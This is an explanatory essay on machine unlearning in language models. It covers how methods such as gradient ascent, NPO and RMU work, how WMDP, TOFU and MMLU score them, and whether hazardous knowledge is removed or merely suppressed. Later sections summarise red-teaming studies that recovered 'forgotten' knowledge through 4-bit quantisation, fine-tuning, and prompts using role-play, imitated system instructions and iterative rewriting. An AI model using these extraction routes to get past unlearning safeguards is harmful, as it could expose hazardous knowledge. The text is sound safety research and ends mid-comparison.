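# If a Model Loses a Dangerous Ability but Keeps Its General Skills, Is the Ability Still There?

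## How developers make a language model forget, and how they score it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen fact or ability but keeps its other knowledge and skills. It began as a response to privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. Researchers have since proposed it as a safeguard against misuse, reasoning that a language model without knowledge of dangerous biology would be little help to someone planning an attack with a pathogen.

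Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters. Before the change, the model correctly answered 63.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Afterwards it answered 31.2% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model had lost most of its ability to answer the hazardous biology questions and, by that measure, almost nothing else. Both scores are consistent with the procedure having removed the knowledge, but also with the model still having the knowledge and no longer using it. To tell which happened, we first need to look at what the procedure changes.

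### What there is to change

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the function behaves. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, and anyone who has a copy of them has a copy of the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes as a piece of text passes through its stack of layers, so they change with every input.

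Pretraining sets the model's weights. The developer starts with random weights, runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. The loss measures how badly the model predicted those words, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single fact is spread over many weights, and that those weights also help encode other facts.

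Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, selected body of text, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining costs. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss function. Developers could instead filter out the dangerous text and pretrain from scratch, but that is too expensive to repeat for every existing model.

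### Four ways to drive knowledge out

Unlearning methods generally use two sets of text. The forget set covers the target knowledge, meaning the facts or abilities the developer wants to remove. The retain set represents general skills, meaning everything else the model can do.

The oldest common method is gradient ascent, which *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed for language models. The developer computes the ordinary loss on the forget set, then moves the weights in the direction that raises it, whereas normal training lowers it. Each step makes the true continuation of a forget-set text less probable.

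The ordinary loss cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a procedure that maximises it has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a simple classifier to show that when the model already gives the unwanted answer almost no probability, the next training step still pushes that probability down at full strength. In their language-model experiments, general performance soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call "catastrophic collapse". Nothing in the loss protects general skills, so the developer's only safeguard is to stop training early.

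Gradient difference builds the protection in. Its loss is

loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

and training makes this sum as small as possible. The minus sign rewards errors on the forget set, while the second term penalises errors on the retain set. The number α sets the exchange rate. Suppose a change to the weights would raise the forget loss by 1 and the retain loss by 2. With α at 0.2 the sum falls by 0.6 and training favours the change; with α at 1 the sum rises by 1 and training avoids it. At α = 0 the method is plain gradient ascent again, as Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out. They also show how experimenters protect general skills a second time, by selection. For their main results they chose settings at which accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

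Zhang and colleagues took another route with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which replaces the forget term with one that fades. They adapted it from a method that fine-tunes models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

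loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive setting. Differentiating this shows that each example's push is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. As the answer becomes less probable, the multiplier shrinks towards zero. With β at 1, an answer that has sunk to a hundredth of its original probability gets about 2% of the push that gradient ascent would give it. As β approaches zero the fading disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In practice developers add a retain loss here too. With that addition, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of a test set on which earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

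The Zephyr result came from a different kind of method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on activations and leaves output probabilities out of the loss altogether. The developer picks one layer of the model, keeps a frozen copy of the original for comparison, and draws a random direction u that stays the same throughout. The loss then has two terms:

- The forget term is the squared distance between the layer's activations on forget-set text and the vector c × u, where c is a number that sets how large those activations should become.
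- The retain term, multiplied by a weight α, is the squared distance between the layer's activations on retain-set text and the frozen copy's activations on the same text.

Minimising the sum means that the later layers receive a large, meaningless signal that they cannot process well when the input is hazardous biology, and roughly their usual signal when it is ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it. The weights in the other 29 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers therefore do not change, and they still hold whatever part of the biology they held before. Minimising the loss does not show how much that is or whether anyone could use it.

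The choice of retain set is a compromise. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for the purpose, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on text too similar to the forget set restored the knowledge that the forget term was removing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) likewise uses broad factual data to preserve general knowledge. Newer methods keep appearing, but NPO and RMU remain the usual baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares its method with both, but only with RMU on its larger models.

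### The tests

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the standard test for hazardous knowledge. Specialists wrote its four-option questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). A public list of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues chose knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, borders on it, or forms one component of it. They withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions and found that Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of the more dangerous material, at least for this unlearning method. The unlearning never used the test questions; its biology forget set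 consisted of research papers.

Experimenters score a model by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as its answer, so every question gets an answer. One option in four is right, so a model with no relevant information scores 25% on average, and developers aim for that score when they make a model unlearn something. A score of zero would be a bad sign, because a model can avoid the right option every time only if it still has some information about which option is right.

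The 25% expected from guessing also affects how to interpret a drop in score. If a model either has the answer or guesses blindly, a score of 63.7% means it has about 52% of the answers, and 31.2% means it has about 8%. That 8% is small but probably not due to luck, because blind guessing on 1,273 questions would rarely give a score more than two or three points from 25%.

A realistic floor can also lie above 25% because some questions test harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that a manual check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions found 20 of this kind. A model that guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its original 58% accuracy on the other 20 would score about 30%. Pushing the score lower would mean removing some of the harmless knowledge.

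General skills usually mean MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built from 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Chance is again 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the authors put expert performance at roughly 90%. Li and colleagues used MMLU beside WMDP on three models, with these results for RMU (per cent correct, before and after):

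| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr. They left its hazardous biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowered its MMLU score to between 40.7% and 51.2%.

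An average over 57 subjects can hide large losses in a few of them. If two subjects lost 30 points each and the others lost nothing, the average would fall by about one point, which is the size of Zephyr's drop. Li and colleagues report losses of this kind. RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, two MMLU subjects that they had hoped to keep. "General skills intact" therefore means intact on average, with damage in subjects close to the target.

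Whatever questions WMDP uses, it has no model to compare the unlearned one with, because nobody has a second Zephyr that went through the same pretraining without the hazardous biology. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with invented facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. An unlearning method then has to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts are fictional, no model can have learned them earlier, so it is easy to make a comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining ones.

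For each question about an author the model was meant to forget, Maini and colleagues compute the ratio of the probability the model gives several wrong answers to the probability it gives a reworded correct one. They then use a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios with the distribution from a model never trained on those authors. Forgetting counts as good when the test finds no significant difference between the two. They tried four methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none achieved this while leaving the model usable.

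*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. But success on TOFU may not carry over to hazardous biology. Information about TOFU's fictional authors enters the model late, in a short burst of fine-tuning, and has few ties to anything else in it. Hazardous biology enters during pretraining, mixed in with ordinary biology.

### Suppression and removal

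"Unlearning" can refer to either suppression or removal of the target knowledge in a model such as Zephyr. Suppression means that the model stops showing the knowledge but its weights still hold it, so some procedure could bring it out. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so no method can extract it from them.

Suppression can produce much the same scores as the Zephyr case. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers its activations away from the target material while it runs. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47% and the MMLU score from 58.90% to 58.05%, much the same pattern as RMU's. Turning the steering off fully restores the original model. A model can therefore fall to near chance on WMDP, with MMLU nearly unchanged,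 and still have all its knowledge. This does not prove that RMU also suppresses knowledge.

Researchers disagree about what the methods are for. Li and colleagues presented RMU as removing hazardous knowledge, so that a user who got past the model's refusals still could not obtain it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention and class RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as removal. But a method intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. The gradient-ascent loss rewards only a lower probability for certain words after certain prompts, and a model can achieve that by keeping the fact and blocking it from the output.

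The difference may be tolerable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the company can screen requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning again before serving the result, as Li and colleagues suggest. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough in many commercial settings, as long as the model does not reproduce the material in expected use. However, they found no commercial product that claimed to use unlearning.

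Once the weights are public, these safeguards are gone. Anyone can download the model, fine-tune it, rewrite its activations and keep trying for years, and the developer cannot take it back. Suppression protects only as long as it is difficult to undo. Shankar and colleagues conclude that hazardous knowledge should be removed, while suppression can be enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text. Li and colleagues said that their unlearning did not address people reteaching the material to an open model.

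## What intact general skills can and cannot show

After unlearning, Zephyr's score on hazardous biology fell by half and its MMLU score by one point. One explanation is that the biology is still in the weights, because taking it out would have done more damage. Stated in full, the argument is:

1. **Entanglement.** Target knowledge and general skills depend on the same weights, so removing the knowledge damages the skills.
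2. **Smallest change.** Training makes the smallest change to the weights that satisfies its loss. The smallest change that silences a piece of knowledge is usually a block between the knowledge and the output.
3. The general skills are intact.
4. So the model still has the knowledge, behind a block.

If entanglement had no exceptions, entanglement and the intact skills would be enough to establish the conclusion. The smallest-change premise is a separate reason to expect a block, even for knowledge that a developer could remove without damaging other skills.

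### Is the knowledge entangled with everything else?

In a very small network, deleting one feature can damage another that shares its dimension, while blocking the first feature's output can leave the other intact. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis. When they deleted that axis, the network could no longer detect B, but its average error on A more than doubled. They then tried freezing the compressing half of the network, so that B's representation could not change, and training the output layer to stop reporting B. Detection of B fell to chance, and the error on A did not change. Resetting a single number in the output layer to its old value raised detection of B from 0.50 to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5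 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment shows that a feature can be blocked without harming the one that shares its axis, but not that ordinary training would produce such a block.

Exact opposites are an extreme case. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between directions A and B, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie on one line. Samanta and colleagues prove that a linear edit can delete B and leave A unchanged as long as the two don't lie on one line, but the edit must amplify some signal by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum factor is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5 and about 7 at ρ = 0.99. Entanglement is therefore a matter of degree, and an edit can remove knowledge that only partly overlaps with other knowledge while amplifying signals very little.

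Language models show the same range. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models memorised them. In a second version, they attached random strings to the repeated stories. They then searched for the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switched them off. Removing the natural stories damaged the models' general language ability more than removing the random strings did, and one of the two search methods worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the stories. They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach the solution that stores memorised text in separate features.

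This entanglement comes from how developers usually train models, and they could use a different method. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, reserving certain neurons for each repeated story. Switching those neurons off closed more than half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, and the models then did as well on ordinary text as conventionally trained ones.

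Overlap can also be one-sided. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that the components a model uses for general reasoning appear to be a subset of those it uses to reproduce memorised, noisy examples. If so, deleting every component used for memorisation would also destroy the reasoning, but a developer could delete only those that reasoning doesn't use and leave the reasoning intact.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried something similar on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They split some of its weight matrices into components, ranked these by how strongly the loss depends on them across a large sample of text, and deleted the ones that matter little on average. The edited model kept these shares of its original performance:

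| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. The edit did not target any subject, and these tests measured only what the model produced, so they do not establish that the knowledge was removed. The results are still evidence against the idea that everything in a model depends on everything else.

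Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use two quantities that help to show which knowledge a model could lose without wider loss. The self-influence of a training example is the probability that a model gets it right after training on the full data, minus the same probability for a model trained on everything except that example. Its cross-influence is the same difference measured on some other example. Forgetting an example with high self-influence and low cross-influence has little effect on the model's other answers, but if both are high, other answers get worse too.

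Suppose a model trained on a randomly invented birth date picks the right option out of four 98% of the time, and a model that never saw the date does so 25% of the time. The self-influence is 0.73. The cross-influence on every other question is zero because nothing else follows from the date, so the model could lose the date completely without doing any worse on tests of general skills. Deeb and Roger tested a similar case with randomly generated birth years. After two of their three unlearning methods, fine-tuning could not bring back most of the years, although the models had kept nearly all their accuracy on the retained material.

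Coding is at the opposite extreme. Writing a program takes logic, arithmetic, careful reading of instructions and keeping track of many details, and a model learns these skills partly from the same texts that it learns coding from. A model that had really lost the ability to code would almost certainly be worse at many other things.

Hazardous biology includes both isolated facts and knowledge connected to other subjects. An exact quantity or the name of a strain is an isolated fact, like a birth date, whereas how viruses replicate is ordinary biology with ties to many other subjects. An intact MMLU score is some evidence that the model still understands the ordinary biology, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model retains the isolated facts.

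### Does training find the smallest change?

Developers keep the training steps in unlearning small to protect general skills. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared learning rates, the settings that scale each step. Three common unlearning benchmarks used peak rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas the training of Llama 3 8B used 0.0003.

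The same researchers found a simple way to expose how little the weights had moved. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. It rounds the weight to the nearest multiple of a step size

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.330 to 0.325. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, and both round to 0.3, so the rounding undoes the unlearning of that weight.

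Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that included some protection of general skills, the models showed an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. This is strong evidence of suppression, because rounding adds no information about the articles or novels, so whatever the rounded models could answer must already have been in the unlearned weights.

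A model can pass the rounding test and still have the ability, because a block on the ability can be large enough to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that resists 4-bit rounding and preserves performance on the retain set while perturbing only about 0.1% of the parameters.

A small change to a model does not necessarily mean that the ability was blocked rather than erased, but there are reasons to expect a block. Gradient ascent and NPO reward only a change in output probabilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows that a model's output can contain almost no information about a sensitive answer if the last stage of the model, which turns activations into words, is insensitive to that information. The information in the activations feeding that stage has a lower limit that does not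 depend on the last stage. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that, during unlearning, some neurons came to suppress the target knowledge in the output.

The toy networks of Samanta and colleagues are a counterexample. When the researchers unfroze the compressing half and let it learn at the same rate as the output layer, training not only blocked the output but also shrank B's contribution to the compressed representation to about 1% of its former size. Much the same happened when they trained only the other 15 outputs and put no penalty on B. B was statistically independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared space could only interfere with their reconstruction. Training reduced this interference, and the average error on the other outputs fell by a third. Even then the removal was incomplete, because a flexible probe (a separate classifier trained to detect B from the compressed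 numbers) could still detect it with a score of 0.72.

In that experiment, protecting the other skills weakened the target, the opposite of what the entanglement premise would suggest. But the effect depended on B being present in the training inputs. When the researchers set B to zero throughout, its contribution did not shrink at all. A retain set of Wikipedia articles is probably closer to this second condition, because it contains little hazardous biology. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave like their networks.

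### How far intact skills should change anyone's mind

Both premises have exceptions, so intact general skills cannot prove suppression. They may still be evidence for it. Bayes' rule gives their weight:

odds of "hidden" afterwards = odds of "hidden" before × (probability of intact skills if hidden) / (probability of intact skills if gone)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, intact skills are equally likely either way and the odds stay where they were. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the knowledge is either wholly hidden or wholly gone, that the two are equally likely at the start, and that "intact" means a loss of less than two points on MMLU. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

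| Target | Intact if hidden | Intact if gone | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "hidden" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One birth date | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Hazardous biology | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Coding | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |

The first column of probabilities stays below 1 because an imprecise block also damages other skills. For example, RMU's side effects on virology and computer security do not show that RMU removed anything.

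The entanglement premise determines the "gone" column, and so nearly the whole result. The smallest-change premise belongs in the starting odds rather than the ratio, because it is a reason to expect suppression whatever the MMLU score is. Someone who started at four to one in favor of suppression because of that premise would already be at 80% before looking at MMLU. The score would then raise their odds for the biology to twelve to one, or 92%.

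The example so far assumes that a developer unlearns once and reports whatever happens. In practice, developers try many settings and keep one that does little damage, as Deeb and Roger did with their 5% limit. Suppose a developer tries ten settings on the biology and publishes a model if at least one leaves general skills intact. Suppose too that the method either hides the knowledge at every setting or removes it at every setting, and that the ten outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is practically 1, if the method hides the knowledge, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97, if it removes it. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.03, so a published model with intact general skills raises the probability that the knowledge is hidden from 50% to just under 51%.

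Selection works differently if some settings hide the knowledge and others remove it. With 100 candidate models, half of each kind, the same invented figures mean that 45 of the 50 models that hide the biology would pass the test of general skills, along with 15 of the 50 that have lost it. Three in four of the models that pass would then still hold the biology. If removal does do more damage, this is a reason to be suspicious of published models in general. But it is not a reason to check the MMLU score of one particular published model, because every model that passed the selection has a good score.

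Most of the case for suppression therefore has to come from tests where hidden and absent knowledge would give very different results. In the held-out recovery test, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on others that nobody could guess from them. Each test set had 157 four-option questions, so a model without the facts would score about 25%, and guessing would reach 50% less than once in a billion attempts. A high score is overwhelming evidence that the facts were still in the weights. For facts from pretraining, the researchers recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

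### An exact meaning for "gone"

Deeb and Roger express removal as an equation:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the correct answer to a question. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent.

Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is 1948. In an imagined second world, the year was 1949 and all the training texts give that date instead. A developer in each world trains a model and then applies the same unlearning procedure. Someone who understands the whole process then receives one model's weights without knowing which world it comes from. If the mutual information is zero, this person can do no better than a coin toss at telling which year is correct in that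 world. The two models' weights may well differ, since training involves chance, but none of the differences depend on the founding year.

If the two years are equally likely at the start, the uncertainty is one bit. If an analyst could then name the right year from the weights three times out of four, the remaining uncertainty would be at most 0.81 bits. The weights would therefore hold at least 0.19 bits of information about the year, and removal would have failed. This test doesn't depend on what the model replies when a user asks about the WHO, so a model that gave the year only after a secret password would still fail.

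As Deeb and Roger say, the definition suits only facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model could lose every trace of texts about the WHO's founding and still have the information that the WHO is a United Nations agency and that the United Nations dates from 1945. That is enough to infer that the WHO began after the Second World War, so the mutual information is above zero. Reducing it to zero would mean removing general history too. The equation therefore works best for isolated facts such as exact dates, which are also the facts for which intact general skills are the weakest evidence.

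Abilities are also harder to test this way. To test for coding, a researcher would have to divide it into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others, which Deeb and Roger consider hard to do. The equation also doesn't require the model to keep its general skills, so replacing every weight with a random number would satisfy it perfectly.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real model, because that would take many training runs in worlds with different answers, so the held-out recovery test is used as a stand-in. High accuracy on the held-out facts means the mutual information must be high, but low accuracy only makes it likely that it is low. A method might have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, in which case fine-tuning on some facts would not uncover the rest.

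Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also use mutual information, but they use it to measure how much a model's activations reveal about whether a text belonged to the forget set. Activations might mark a text about an author as familiar without containing the author's date of birth. A high value therefore suggests a privacy risk, but does not by itself show that the answer to any particular question is still in the weights.

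### Resemblance to a model that never had the knowledge

The older standard compares the unlearned model with a never-trained model, one trained from the start without the target material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this standard. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance, so each procedure produces a range of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. A common looser version allows small differences. For every set S of possible models it requires

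Pr(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

A model can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose one article in F gives the WHO's founding year, and so do a hundred other articles in D. A model retrained without F would still learn the year from those other articles. An unlearned model that matches it passes the comparison, even though its weights contain the year. A model that has lost the year entirely and produces nonsense whenever the WHO comes up would satisfy Deeb and Roger's equation but fail the comparison, because no retrained model would behave like that.

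For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of what the developer wants to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish two aims. "Untraining" removes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, as when a person asks a company to delete their data. "Unlearning" removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate, so the result should be compared with a model that never trained on any instance of it. If the model would have learned the concept from other texts anyway, perfect untraining can mean leaving the model unchanged, while unlearning would require a large change. The researchers exclude very general capabilities from their definition because these may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out.

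The two 2026 proposals give "unlearning" nearly opposite meanings. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call machine unlearning. They count the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning proper, whereas Yoon and colleagues consider it a matter of policy, because somebody has to decide where dangerous chemistry ends and ordinary chemistry begins. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and RMU as "obfuscation", which makes a model unreliable on certain inputs. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it out while the weights stay fixed. By that criterion, it classes RMU and NPO as erasure, while accepting that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. Classing RMU as erasure in this sense is compatible with Deeb and Roger's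 finding that most of the information was still in the weights.

Critics of the retraining standard point out that nobody is going to retrain a frontier model to check one deletion. Yoon and colleagues reply that developers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model, or claim only that their model no longer discloses the material. They also accept that non-disclosure is often enough.

Under their standard, intact general skills can mean that unlearning failed. Suppose a company trained a model on mathematical reasoning copied without permission from a competitor's system, which made the model better at mathematics in general, and the company must now unlearn the material. If the model refused to reproduce the copied solutions but kept its improved mathematics, unlearning would have failed, because a model that had never seen the solutions would be worse at mathematics. The unlearned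 model should have the same general skills as a model never trained on the material, and these may be lower than the skills it had before. Comparing MMLU scores before and after unlearning cannot show whether the two models match.

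## Asking the unlearned model in other ways

The easiest way to look for hidden knowledge is to leave the weights alone and change the question. A tester might translate it, set it in a story or surround it with unrelated text. If the unlearned model then answers correctly, the answer came from the weights, from something in the new prompt, or from a guess. Only an answer from the weights shows that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, so a good test has to rule out the other two.

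### The Harry Potter model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17 earlier papers and found that none had tested unlearned models with prompts in other languages or with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. They then ran eight tests on one model, "Who's Harry Potter". Eldan and Russinovich had made this model in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text that replaced everything specific to the novels with generic content.

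The unlearned model's makers measured how much it had forgotten with a score called Familiarity. The model continues a passage related to the Harry Potter novels, and GPT-4 grades the continuation, giving full credit only for details unique to the novels. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original. Using jailbreaks or showing it a plot summary or the opening lines of the first book raised its score modestly, but the score stayed below the original model's.

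Lynch and colleagues got a very different result with 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4. Most of the gap between the unlearned model and the original disappeared when the models chose between two answers, and the unlearned model did better than the original when they wrote short answers. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model raises its Familiarity score by using the vocabulary that the fine-tuning had taught the unlearned model to avoid, whereas it can choose between A and B without using any of that vocabulary. Guessing gets half of the two-option questions right, so the short answers are better evidence that the knowledge had survived.

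### Two forgotten authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, ran a larger test of this kind in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. Microsoft Research (2026) announced the work on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, on all 200 of TOFU's fictional authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of these, which work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, did badly even on plain questions once the forget set grew. The researchers therefore attacked only the four that change the weights: NPO, two related methods (SimNPO and AltPO), and RMU.

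For the attack, each model was trained to forget 40 question-and-answer pairs about two authors. On plain questions, three of the four models scored close to the maximum of 1 on Forget Quality, TOFU's statistical comparison with a model never trained on those pairs. SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. With so few questions, though, the comparison can miss fairly large differences.

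A second language model then rewrote the questions in eight styles, which included giving the tested model a role to play, invoking authority, imitating system instructions, posing a hypothetical case and asking it to complete a text. When an attempt failed, the second model revised the prompt and tried again. The average share of replies that counted as leaks was 87.5% before unlearning. After unlearning, it was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU. Multiple-choice versions produced leaks 45% to 70% of the time, while imitated system instructions did so at least 85% of the time.

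These figures suggest that unlearning achieved almost nothing, but they depend on what counts as a leak. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The scores had a correlation of 0.924 with simple word overlap with the reference answer. A false answer can share many words with a true one if both use the same sentence pattern. When asked about one author's parents, the SimNPO model replied that they were an architect and a journalist. That reply scored 0.739 and so counted as a leak, although in TOFU the parents are a florist and a game developer.

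Gupta and colleagues found this error themselves when one of them checked ten replies by hand without seeing the scores. The human and automatic verdicts agreed on seven. Of the other three, the automatic scoring had counted two false answers as leaks, and one true answer had scored just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but they include three from RMU, the method with the highest leak rate. Two of those three were wrong, and the third was a general remark about the author's themes that the checker counted as a partial leak.

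Some of the true answers were easy to guess, including the paper's main example of a leak, that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Another was that he is male. Other answers are much harder to explain as guesses. The AltPO model named the French literary prize he wins in TOFU, and the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. Neither prompt contained the answer. For these facts at least, unlearning had left the knowledge in the weights.

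### The missing comparison

A model trained without the two authors would also produce some "leaks" under the 0.2 rule, because it would have learned TOFU's sentence patterns from the other 198 authors and could guess birthplaces from surnames. Gupta and colleagues did not run the attack on such a model, although computing Forget Quality already requires one.

There is evidence that its score would be well above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on everything except TOFU's forget set still leaked a considerable portion of the target answers, including some that seem hard to infer. It attributes this to similarities between the forgotten authors and the retained ones. That experiment used a different leak rule, so its rate isn't directly comparable.

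The missing number could change the conclusion. Let o be the leak rate before unlearning, u the rate afterwards and f the rate for a never-trained model. If replies count as leaks either because the model has the fact or because of guesses and scoring errors at rate f, the share of the original knowledge that the attack still reaches is

share = (u − f) / (o − f)

For NPO, u is 72.8% and o is 87.5%, so the share is 83% if f is zero, 74% if f is 30%, and 16% if f is 70%. Nobody has measured f for this attack, so we can't tell from the leak rates how much knowledge survived unlearning.

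A stricter rule gives much lower rates. Gupta and colleagues adapted their attack from Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, who used a language model to rewrite each question, keep the most promising versions and rewrite those, with up to 4,220 prompts per question. Their judge was told to be conservative. It did not accept a surname as a leak of a full name, and it rejected vague replies that scored around 0.8. These are the leak rates for the methods that both teams attacked:

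| Method | Rybak and colleagues, plain question | Rybak and colleagues, after the search | Gupta and colleagues, attack average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 36.25% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 60.00% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 30.00% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 16.50% | 84.3% |

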